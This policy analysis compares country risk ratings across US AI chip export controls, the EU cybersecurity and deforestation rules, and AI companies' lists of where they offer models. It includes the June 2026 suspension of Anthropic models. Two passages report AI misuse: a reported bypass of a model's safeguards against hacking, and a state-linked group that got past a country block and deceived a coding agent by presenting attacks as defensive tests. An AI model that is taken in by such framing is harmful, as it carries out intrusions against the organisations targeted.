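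The summary does not describe a way off the list, such as a test that a country could pass or a date by which BIS must review its status. The upgrade of the Emirates suggests how removal might work, since BIS published a new rule after a political agreement with a government it wanted closer ties with. A listed government could also comment on the November rule, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS must weigh each country's controls when it reviews licences, so a country that improves its controls should at least see more approvals. But a finance minister deciding whether to pay for 50 more customs inspectors could not know whether they would be enough to get the country off the list.

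### American companies abroad

The exemption for American-owned buyers covers the country licence but not the separate worldwide control on renting out computing power. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this control has no exception for data centres that American companies operate. An American operator in Johor can therefore import chips without a country licence, but needs a licence to give Chinese customers large amounts of computing power.

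The exemption may not last either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president recently commented on possible restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether these will become policy. For now, it makes economic sense for a South-east Asian buyer to rent from an American cloud company instead of owning chips. Hendrichs expects firms that rent to notice the rule less than telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own hardware.

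### The worldwide limit on rented computing power

The second control applies equally in Japan, Germany and Malaysia. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of TPP. That threshold equals about 750 H100s, or closer to 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have more than twice the H100's score.

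This is a low limit. If 750 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties on model developers. According to WilmerHale, the abandoned Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice this amount as a low-volume order without a licence. The threshold covers "linked data centres", sites that pool their work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, which would be awkward for training one large model but workable for running many copies of a small one.

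The control also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Manila takes on a large Chinese customer in its third year, the operator needs American permission, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Existing operators had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to keep serving such customers. An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for online shops and social media companies, if the seller reports the arrangement. It does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

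The headquarters test here uses a list of arms-embargoed countries that has little to do with AI. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Haiti, the Central African Republic and Cambodia, as well as China, among these countries, of which there are 22. Secret training of frontier models by Haitian companies is not a serious concern. The loss to Haiti is probably tiny, because few companies there would rent 750 of these chips, but the example shows how a country class can acquire consequences that the people who drew it up never considered.

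BIS also considers part of this ban to have been in force since 2023. The rule issued that year covered chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads those words to include chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the capacity. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. Many operators and their lawyers had read the rule differently, with some reason, because BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity as a service, as WilmerHale point out. A Malaysian operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025, believing it was legal, may now have to consider whether to report itself to the US government.

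### How Malaysia and Singapore replied

Malaysia's government promised to comply with the rule. Two days after its release, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would seek clarification from Washington and inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements were clear, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and asked to see the shipping manifests.

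Johari and BIS may be making different claims. A country can be a risky place for chips without any particular tenant being guilty, just as an insurer can charge more for a neighbourhood without accusing its residents. The trade figures in the previous section are some evidence for that kind of risk. But a government cannot easily correct a problem if nobody tells it which companies are involved. The two governments even disagree about which suspects are Malaysian. The United States blacklisted three companies that it described as Malaysian, and the Malaysian government replied that only two of them were. Malaysia has nevertheless pledged to tell data-centre operators not to serve any blacklisted firm.

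The rule also exposed how little the Malaysian government knows about the country's data centres. The trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, called this understandable, since operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the servers. Without customer details, the ministry would have struggled to show the United States that the customers were harmless.

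The ministry expects to collect customer information under the planned disclosure duty for data centres. Johari announced the duty on 12 November, a few days before the rule came out, so the listing did not prompt it, though earlier American pressure over smuggling may have. He has since said that it will cover only chips subject to American export controls, so Malaysia is using an American definition of which chips to count. A separate data-centre bill may reach parliament in 2027.

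In response, Singapore began talks with the United States about trusted access for companies in Singapore, its ministries said on 17 November. Hendrichs thinks Singapore cares less about the volume of trade than about its standing as a trusted hub.

### What analysts expect

Delay is the main worry. Hendrichs expects new projects to lose months, and says lenders will wait if a developer cannot tell them when the chips will arrive. Some Malaysian deals went on hold even before the rule came out. Investors and lenders have since begun to reassess the sector, according to The Straits Times. Non-American operators that rely on Chinese customers have the most to lose, since they may need one licence for the hardware and another for the service.

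The expected damage to Malaysia's economy as a whole is modest. The Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case is a loss of 0.19 percentage points from growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. By comparison, the economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The worst case assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and that developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. If licences took two years instead, the loss would presumably be much larger, and it would fall heavily on Johor.

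Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, gave another reason for calm. Large Western companies, he said, dominate the country's biggest data centres and use most of the capacity themselves. These companies may also qualify for the American exemption. If he is right, the sector could keep growing while Malaysian and other Asian operators make up less of it. That might reduce diversion, but it would be an odd result for governments that wanted data centres partly to have some computing power of their own.

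Several experts CNA interviewed also see an opportunity for the region. Indonesia might pass a dedicated strategic trade law, and Thailand might finally implement its framework. Wihardja calls the rule "a good wake-up call" and thinks stronger controls would attract investment in the medium and long run. This seems plausible for Thailand, which already has a framework. Indonesia would have to write the law, train officials to recognise a restricted server and persuade BIS that the system works, without a published standard to meet.

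### The EU's attempt to designate countries

The European Commission, by contrast, wanted a country list to keep European networks free of equipment that a hostile state might exploit. Since 2020 the EU has had voluntary security measures for 5G mobile networks, under which member states can restrict high-risk suppliers. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 had imposed restrictions. In January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules as part of a new Cybersecurity Act.

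The proposal would have let the Commission designate a country as a source of cybersecurity risk. Any supplier based in that country, or controlled by someone there, would have become high-risk automatically, without anyone examining its products. Mobile operators would have had three years to remove key components from such suppliers. The Commission could also have acted in 18 critical sectors, including energy, health, cloud services and data centres. The list would have affected which routers and servers the European cloud company could install at home, whatever it decided about Johor.

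The criteria concerned the state, not its companies. They included whether national law makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether courts and democratic bodies could prevent abuse, and whether hackers had attacked others from the country's territory. The text named no country, but China was fairly obviously the likely first candidate, because since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours.

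Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, raised the main legal objection. It argued that excluding suppliers because of their country of origin, without technical evidence, would breach the EU's trade obligations and its principles of fairness, non-discrimination and proportionality. The proposal is most vulnerable to this objection where it classifies suppliers automatically. A company could open its source code to inspectors, build its factories in Hungary and have a clean record, and still be classed as high-risk. Member states could also object, because the EU treaties leave national security to national governments, and deciding which foreign states are dangerous is very close to a national security decision.

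In late November 2026 the member states dropped the power to designate countries because they feared that China would retaliate. They chose to have companies judged individually instead. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text before the bill can become law, so the power could in principle come back in the negotiations.

The retreat from country ratings makes the law fairer to companies, but it has drawbacks. Even a supplier with honest engineers may have to obey a state that orders it to hand over a flaw or install an update. This risk belongs to the country more clearly than the diversion of chips does, and inspecting a router today cannot rule out an order next year. An assessor who judges companies one at a time must either consider the home state's laws, which in effect restores the country rating, or ignore the most serious part of the risk. The 5G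 experience also shows that many governments do not decide when each decision needs its own file and political courage.

But a country designation would have given China a single, very public event to respond to. A ban on one supplier in one sector is easier to explain as a technical matter, and it may be easier to reverse, since a company can sell a subsidiary or change owners faster than a state can change its legal system.

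### Deciders, evidence and appeals

A small group of officials in one government makes the American decisions. They can act quickly, but they may disagree. WilmerHale sees the Treasury and National Security Council's authorship of the November rule as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue it. The Commission would have had to apply criteria from a law that the European Parliament and the member states had debated. This process would have been slower, but it would have given a designated country written criteria to argue about.

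In the American case, BIS gives a conclusion about five countries, and outsiders have to guess at its reasons from trade statistics and prosecutions. Politics may also play a part. Donald Trump was leaving for talks with Xi Jinping in China as the rule came out, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that it could serve as a "fresh bargaining chip". If a deal with China later relaxed the controls, Malaysia's treatment might change even though the risk of smuggling through it had not. The European criteria were easier to check, because anyone can read a country's reporting law. But everyone could also see in advance which countries the criteria pointed to, and China objected without waiting for a designation.

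A listed country has little chance of a formal appeal in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the rule, exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger could still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers. WilmerHale thinks it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, because BIS supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access and Congress has not passed it. But this doubt concerns the control on rented computing and would not help Malaysia much against the licence requirement for physical shipments. Talks with Washington, like those Singapore has begun, are probably a better use of Malaysia's time.

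A state that the Commission designated might have had a better chance in court. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that affected it, although Venezuela later lost on the substance. Under the member states' version of the bill, no country would be designated, so none could sue on that basis, but a company that had lost its European customers could go to court and ask for the reasons.

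The United States publicly lists powerful rivals, including China and Russia, in its arms-embargoed group. Governments have found it harder to list countries whose goodwill they need. The Diffusion Rule offended allies and lasted four months, and the European power failed before the Commission could use it. The five countries on the November list need American chips and have less power to retaliate, which may be one reason Malaysia's ministers promised within days to comply.

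## How it is decided where AI models are offered

AI companies mostly choose for themselves which countries to serve, and they explain little about how they choose. OpenAI sells access to its API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to its models, in all five countries on the US diversion list. A programmer in Kuala Lumpur can use OpenAI's models whatever happens to Malaysia's chip licences. In June 2026 the US government overrode one company's choice, and for nearly three weeks nobody in the United States or abroad could use that company's most capable public model.

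### Services, weights and government sales

"Deploying a model in a country" can mean three things, and a country may be safe for one of them and dangerous for another.

Developers often offer a model in a country just as a service. The model runs on servers elsewhere, and only requests and answers cross the border. The developer keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can close an account the same day. The country matters because of what its users might do with the answers, and because its police might force users to hand over their conversations.

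A developer can also place the weights on servers in the country. Customers may ask for this because a law or regulator requires their data to stay nearby. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes both arrangements. "Global endpoints" send each request to whichever region has spare capacity, while "regional endpoints" keep storage and processing inside a chosen area, such as Japan, India or Singapore. A working copy of Claude must therefore sit on servers in Singapore, which BIS considers an unacceptable diversion risk for chips. Both judgements can be reasonable, because smuggling a chip may take only a false invoice, while stealing the weights requires breaking into a guarded server. If the weights are stolen, however, the developer cannot get them back.

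Finally, a developer can sell a model to the country's government, either as a service from abroad or as a copy on a ministry's own machines. Most of the risk then comes from the agency that buys it. OpenAI's API list includes Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. This means a shopkeeper in Yangon can use the service, but the list does not show whether OpenAI would sell to the army.

If the European cloud company wanted to host a developer's closed model in Johor, it would face the second of these questions. The developer might be content to serve millions of Malaysian users but still refuse to let the weights be stored in the company's data centre.

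### The companies' lists

OpenAI publishes a list of the places it supports but not of those it doesn't. China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela are missing from the list. It includes Afghanistan, Eritrea, Sudan and Turkmenistan, so OpenAI is evidently not sorting countries by how repressive their governments are. American sanctions probably explain the absence of Cuba and Iran, but they do not obviously explain the absence of Hong Kong. OpenAI gives no reasons for any entry.

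OpenAI's list does not match the American chip rules either. Haiti and the Central African Republic are both on the list, but both are under an American arms embargo, which limits how much computing power their companies can rent without a licence. A Haitian start-up can therefore build its product on a leading American model but might not be able to rent the chips to train its own.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Aruba and Bermuda, which are not on the company's separate list for its API. The difference is more likely due to paperwork or demand than to risk, because it is hard to think of a danger that users in Bermuda would pose through the API but not through the chatbot.

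A country's absence from a company's list of supported countries is weak evidence that the country is risky in general. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to 95 countries, a few months after the chatbot's launch in July 2023, it left out Canada. Google's chatbot was not available there either, though ChatGPT was. Anthropic is unlikely to have considered Canada more dangerous than the 95 countries it included. A company may stay out of a country because of its privacy law or tax rules, or because it has not yet expanded there.

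### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's country restrictions to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic explained that firms from restricted regions had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

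The main argument is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its staff cannot easily refuse. This risk comes from the company's home country, much like the risk of a forced software update that worried the European Commission. Anthropic's commercial reason is that such companies could train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and compete with firms from the United States and allied countries. An outside body that rated countries by risk would have to decide whether to count competition as a risk, and it probably should not.

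The 50 per cent test leaves room for judgement because Anthropic does not specify how to count indirect stakes. For example, a Chinese company might own 60 per cent of a Singaporean holding company that owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Manila. Multiplying the stakes gives 36 per cent, which is under the limit, but tracing control link by link gives a Chinese majority at each step. Anthropic bars companies whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported jurisdiction, which points to the second reading. The test also differs from the American headquarters test. If three Chinese companies each held 17 per cent of a Malaysian firm, their combined 51 per cent would seem to break Anthropic's rule, but BIS might find no Chinese "ultimate parent".

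Before September 2025, leaving a country off the list denied access only to people on its territory, but under the rule its companies could also lose access everywhere. If the rule had existed in 2023, a Canadian firm's London subsidiary might have lost Claude because Anthropic had not yet launched in Canada. A list that a company draws up for one purpose is a poor basis for a sanction, and a binding rating could have the same problem if lawmakers later attached new consequences to it.

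Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a way for an excluded country or company to appeal. Anthropic's *Where is the Claude API supported?* (2026) advises customers to check its website for updates. The lack of an appeal is easier to defend for a developer than for a regulator, because a refused customer can try a competitor. That defence would no longer hold if every developer had to follow the same rating.

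### Human rights assessments

Some companies assess a country's human rights risks before entering it. The best-known case in cloud computing is Google's decision, announced in December 2020, to open data centres in Saudi Arabia. Campaigners feared that the Saudi state could access dissidents' data. Google told the digital rights group Access Now that an independent assessment had taken place and that it had acted on the findings, but it did not say what it had changed. Human Rights Watch and dozens of other organisations asked Google to halt the project in 2021, but the data centres opened in Dammam in 2023.

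The assessment evidently did not stop the project. It may have changed which services Google offers there, who holds the encryption keys or how staff respond to the police, but outsiders cannot tell. Any of these changes could matter more to a dissident than whether Google operates in the country at all. A country rating would have the advantage of being public, but the raters would not see Google's contracts or technical safeguards. Users would probably learn more from the assessments themselves, published with commercial details removed.

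### The control on model weights

The US government's first attempt to control where models go covered only the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). But companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send such weights abroad without applying for a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. BIS planned strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. An American developer could therefore have put its model on a server in Malaysia that met those conditions.

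The control's lower limit also moved, since it exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, even one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. But it meant that each strong open release, including a Chinese one, could exempt more American models.

BIS never enforced the classification and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The classification did not cover ordinary use of a model over a network, but in June 2026 the government used a different instrument that did.

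### The June 2026 letters

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models: Fable 5, which was on general sale, and the more specialised Mythos 5. Lutnick told the company it would need a licence before providing either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because it covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

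Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

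Officials seem to have acted on a report that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the report to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another account, from a single source, in which officials worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. The two accounts call for different remedies, because better safeguards would address the first problem, while the second is about who has access.

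The legal basis was also new, as BIS had not previously treated access to a running model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other is a rule on goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Although the second ground concerns particular countries, the letter placed the same restrictions on a hospital in Britain as on a Russian intelligence agency.

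A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American and run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began to return the next day. 9to5Mac reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

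The June letters therefore no longer apply, but the powers behind them remain. WilmerHale notes that the November rule added a further provision for notifying individual companies that they need a licence. The government may not need a letter to limit a release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June it also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed to a limited release.

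Hoefer worries that private letters like this add up to a rule that nobody has debated. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That is a good standard, though Anthropic's own country list would not meet it.

### Would a country rating have helped in June?

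Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, but it already blocked users by country. If the letter had named only countries in the worst class of a published rating, the company could probably have cut off those countries within hours and kept serving everyone else, including allies and American customers.

This assumes that the officials feared particular countries. If they thought that anyone could get around the safeguards, blocking a dozen countries would have looked pointless, since a hacker can connect through a server in a country that is not blocked. A ready-made list would also be easier to use. The June order did such broad damage that the government had a strong reason to reverse it quickly, while a block on Venezuela or Belarus would have put far less pressure on the government.

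A rating that binds services would also need a notice period. Chips already installed keep running after a country's chip rating falls, but a clinic that relies on a model could lose access the same day the country's service rating falls. Woodward and Rogoyski relay the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Published criteria and, say, 90 days' notice would partly address that concern, but hostile users would also keep access during the notice period.

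### Getting round a block

The clearest evidence on evasion of country blocks comes from a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic already barred users in China, but the hackers got access anyway and deceived the model by presenting the attacks as defensive tests. The block failed against the kind of user it most needed to stop, though one case doesn't show how many less determined users it turned away.

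Location blocks can also shut out honest users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may have trouble logging in while they travel in an unsupported country, and may still see the error after they return. A country rating would change which countries are on the list but would not make the block more accurate. A longer list would mean more honest users shut out and more people getting around the block.

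### Models that anyone can download

A block on a closed model matters less if a similar one is free to download. In July 2026 the British and American government AI testing institutes assessed how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could hack. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of twenty flaws.

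So in July, blocking access to closed models still denied attackers some capability. But the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and paying customers would get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may have been more useful, though weaker, to a hacker who could not get around the American models' safeguards.

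As open models improve, blocking a country from closed ones does less harm to its people and less to protect anyone else. A block might move the country's users to Chinese suppliers. A student would lose little by switching, but the American developer could no longer see what those users were doing, and Anthropic's monitoring caught the hackers in 2025. The Chinese supply is not guaranteed either, since Beijing could restrict its companies' future releases.

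### People who pay for their government

A bad rating for a whole country is hardest to defend when it is based on the government's behaviour. If the secret police track protesters, that is a strong reason to refuse the interior ministry a contract, but a much weaker reason to refuse service to the protesters, who may have few other sources of information outside state control. Using the service could endanger them if police seize their phones, but they are better placed than a rating body to judge that risk.

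A rating would do less harm if it gave each country separate classes for government sales, the placement of model weights, and public services. A single combined class would lead a cautious developer to apply the worst of the three to everyone. The case for a binding class is probably strongest for weights, because every server in a country is subject to the same courts and police, and a developer that keeps its weights out of a country can usually still serve people there from abroad.

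Where a country requires companies to process its citizens' data within its borders, a ban on placing model weights there would also end lawful service. A government that wanted foreign models out could therefore pass such a law and leave the rating body to take the blame.

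## How a country rating is built

A rating body that expects to be blamed for a country's class must be able to show how it chose that class. BIS, OpenAI and Anthropic publish the names on their lists but not the measurements behind them. The EU Deforestation Regulation, by contrast, uses a binding rating with a public method. Under the regulation, companies that sell cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya or wood in the EU, or export them from it, must make sure that the goods do not come from land cleared of forest after 31 December 2020.

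To help enforce the law, the European Commission gave every country a risk class in May 2025. *EUDR Country Benchmarking Misses the Mark* (Canby and Walkins, 2025) puts the number of countries at 194. According to Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that works on sustainable sourcing, 140 are low risk and 50 are standard, which leaves four at high risk. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all large producers that have lost a lot of forest, are standard risk. The Philippines is low risk, so the European cloud company's two candidates are in different classes here too, for reasons unrelated to chips. Singapore and Thailand, which are on the American diversion list, are also low risk.

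The Commission had to define the harm, choose indicators, find data, decide how to combine the indicators, and set cut-offs. It also had to decide how much judgement to allow, publish the result, and plan a review. A body that rated countries for AI would have to take the same steps.

### Defining the harm

The regulation requires products to be free of deforestation and their producers to have obeyed the laws of the country where they worked. The country classes cover only the first requirement, according to the title of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1093* (2025), which contains the list. A country can therefore be low risk even if loggers there routinely work without permits, as long as its forests are not shrinking much.

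Canby and Walkins, writing for the American non-profit Forest Trends, think this makes the classes misleading. They cite estimates that up to 50 to 90 per cent of deforestation in some tropical countries is illegal. The Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan and the Solomon Islands have long-standing problems with forest governance, yet they share a class with Finland and Norway. A year later, Canby (2026) made the same complaint about Papua New Guinea's low-risk label in *Papua New Guinea and the Failure of EUDR Benchmarking*.

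The Commission can reply that it measured the harm the law required it to measure. But companies that buy from a low-risk country can do lighter checks on legality as well as on deforestation, so the rating in effect relaxes precautions against a harm the Commission did not measure. An AI rating could have the same flaw. If a country earned a good class for preventing chip diversion, developers might be allowed to skip their checks on how its police use AI, even though nobody had assessed that risk.

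### Indicators and data

The regulation's three main indicators are the rate of deforestation and forest degradation, the expansion of farmland for the seven commodities, and trends in their production. According to the European Commission's *On the methodology used for the benchmarking system* (2025), the Commission took its forest-loss figures from the Global Forest Resources Assessment, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles from governments' own reports. The newest edition then available was from 2020, so the classes reflect losses between 2015 and 2020. The farmland and production figures came from another FAO database.

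The Commission left out degradation, which roughly means turning natural forest into plantations, because too few governments reported on it fully. The European Parliament objected in a resolution of 9 July 2025. Its *Deforestation Regulation* (2025) argues that counting degradation would have moved some EU member states into higher classes. The missing data therefore probably helped some countries more than others, including some of the states that approved the list. The Commission replied in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2025) that no internationally recognised data on degradation existed yet, and that it planned to add the indicator at the next review.

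The first test also uses net forest loss. If a country clears 50,000 hectares of natural forest for cattle and plants 50,000 hectares of trees elsewhere, its net loss is zero, but beef from the cleared land would still break the law.

The age of the data may matter even more. According to FAO figures published in 2025, the world's net forest loss is more than 5 million hectares a year, up from 3.6 million a year between 2010 and 2020. Canby and Walkins report that forest loss in the Republic of the Congo rose by 150 per cent in 2024. Classes based on data ending in 2020 could not reflect either increase.

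A rating for chip diversion would start with worse data than one for deforestation, because no organisation keeps a worldwide inventory of chips like the FAO's inventory of forests. Outsiders can also check a government's forest report against satellite images, and the Commission's research centre has mapped the world's forests as they stood in 2020 at a resolution of 10 metres. Satellite images can show a data centre but not who its customers are, and the Malaysian trade ministry does not have full details of those customers either.

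### Cut-offs

A country with no net forest loss between 2015 and 2020 is automatically low risk. A country that lost forest is also low risk if it lost less than 1,000 hectares a year, or if it lost less than 70,000 hectares and less than 0.2 per cent of its forest a year. Three invented countries show how differently these limits affect small and large forests.

| Forest area | Yearly loss must stay below | Share of the forest | Limit that applies |
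|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 hectares | 1,000 hectares | 0.5% | Small-loss exception |
| 10 million hectares | 20,000 hectares | 0.2% | Percentage |
| 100 million hectares | 70,000 hectares | 0.07% | Absolute limit |

The percentage limit applies to countries with between 500,000 and 35 million hectares of forest. Above that, the absolute limit is stricter, so a country with a very large forest can stay in the low-risk class only if it loses a much smaller share of it. This is reasonable if the aim is to save as many hectares as possible.

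The European Parliament complained that the Commission had not explained why it chose thresholds of 0.2 per cent and 70,000 hectares, and noted that the United States falls just below the second. The Commission replied that 0.2 per cent was the rounded average in the FAO's statistics. It did not explain how it arrived at 70,000 hectares, saying only that the thresholds put many countries in the low-risk class, which lets inspectors concentrate on places where deforestation is worse. Anyone can check an average, but knowing how much forest loss is normal doesn't establish how much is acceptable.

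The thresholds seem to capture most deforestation. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) put the share of global forest loss in the higher-risk areas at 95 per cent. This is partly because of the absolute limit, under which a country that loses a great deal of forest can hardly be rated low risk. Even so, the figure is a good answer to critics who say the Commission's classes are useless for finding deforestation. It does not address the main concern of Forest Trends, which is illegality.

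Countries that fail the forest-loss tests can still enter the low class if their area of oil palm, rubber, cocoa, coffee and soya has not expanded, their timber and cattle production has not risen, and their total farmland has not grown. This rule is meant for countries that lose forest to causes such as growing cities. The European Parliament objected that rising wood production may come from lawful forestry that destroys no forest. Global Canopy's *Risk benchmarking for the EU deforestation regulation* recommends a more direct indicator, the share of all commodity-driven deforestation that takes place in a given country or region. This would exclude forest lost to cities, but it would require working out which commodity caused each clearing.

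An AI rating would face a similar choice between a rate and an amount. Suppose one country diverts 2 per cent of its 500,000 chips, and another diverts 20 per cent of its 5,000. The first loses 10,000 chips and the second 1,000. A supplier deciding on a single sale should worry more about the second country, while a government that wants to limit China's total computing power should worry more about the first. For forests, the Commission required most countries to pass both tests, and the same rule would put both of these countries in a worse class.

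### Judgement and sanctions

The Commission allowed some judgement for countries whose forest loss was no more than 25 per cent above the limits (up to 0.25 per cent of their forest, or 87,500 hectares, a year). It consulted each country and scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria. According to a summary by the non-profit Preferred by Nature, the criteria include cooperation agreements with the EU, the strength of national law and enforcement, human rights protections and transparent data. An average of at least 3 moved a country into the low-risk class.

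An average lets high scores offset low ones. A country that scores 5, 5, 1 and 1 averages 3 and is classed as low risk, even if one of the two lowest scores is for enforcement. Judgement could also improve a country's class but not worsen it, because the Commission did not score the governance of countries just inside the limits. It had no way to move a country with little recorded deforestation but widespread corruption into the standard class.

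A country is rated high risk if the UN Security Council or the EU has imposed sanctions on its trade in the relevant goods. The four countries in this class are Belarus, North Korea, Myanmar and Russia. Deforestation does not count toward this rating, so Brazil would stay in the standard class even if its forest loss doubled.

Canby and Walkins call the four high-risk countries politically safe choices. In Fern's joint letter *Ensuring EUDR benchmarking reflects human rights and environmental risks*, 40 organisations ask the Commission not to use UN sanctions as the only test for high risk. The Commission argues, with some justification, that companies cannot carry out due diligence along supply chains in sanctioned countries, so nobody can be confident that the products comply. But this means that the high class reflects how hard a country's exports are to check, while the low class mostly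 reflects how little forest the country has lost. Readers who treat the three classes as steps on one scale will wrongly conclude that Belarus has a worse deforestation problem than Brazil.

### What each class changes

According to the European Commission's *EUDR benchmarking and country classification*, a country's class sets the share of companies buying from it that national authorities should check each year. The share is 1 per cent for low-risk countries, 3 per cent for standard ones and 9 per cent for high-risk ones.

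The low-risk class also reduces a company's own work. Normally a company must collect information about where a product comes from, assess the risk that the product breaks the law, and reduce any risk it finds. A company that buys from a low-risk country only has to collect the information, unless it learns of something that suggests a breach. Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries can file a single simplified declaration instead of one for each sale. Every EU member state is low risk, according to AFP's *EU list of high deforestation risk nations raises eyebrows* (2025), so all small producers in the EU can use this option.

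No class stops a company from buying, although sanctions may. Wrongly putting a country in the standard class therefore means only some paperwork for its exporters and a few more inspections of their customers. Rating a country's risk too low sends inspectors to the wrong places.

The classes also give dishonest traders a reason to lie about origin. A product's class depends on where it was grown or harvested, so Russian plywood sent through Turkey should still count as Russian. With false papers, the importer's yearly chance of a check would fall from 9 to 1 per cent, and the importer would no longer have to do a risk assessment. Canby and Walkins note that the Commission has investigated banned Russian birch plywood entering through Turkey and Kazakhstan, both of which are low risk. They also name China, India, Singapore and Vietnam as low-risk countries that process or re-export wood and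 other goods from riskier places. The rating cannot have caused the plywood trade, because the law does not yet apply, but it could make these routes more attractive. An AI rating that relaxed checks on chips for the Philippines would likewise give smugglers a reason to invent a customer there.

Forest Trends publishes its own country scores, which account for corruption, law enforcement and conflict. The 2025 edition rates 104 countries high risk, 54 medium and 53 low. These scores probably describe illegality better than the Commission's do. But about half of the countries are rated high risk, so the scores would do little to help an inspector decide where to start.

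### Objections and review

The Commission published an outline of its method in October 2024 and a detailed account with the list in May 2025. Publishing the method helped critics, because anyone can look up a country's forest figures and see why it is in its class. A government can also work out roughly how much it would have to reduce forest loss to reach the low class, whereas countries on the American chip list cannot work out how much they would have to reduce smuggling to improve their rating.

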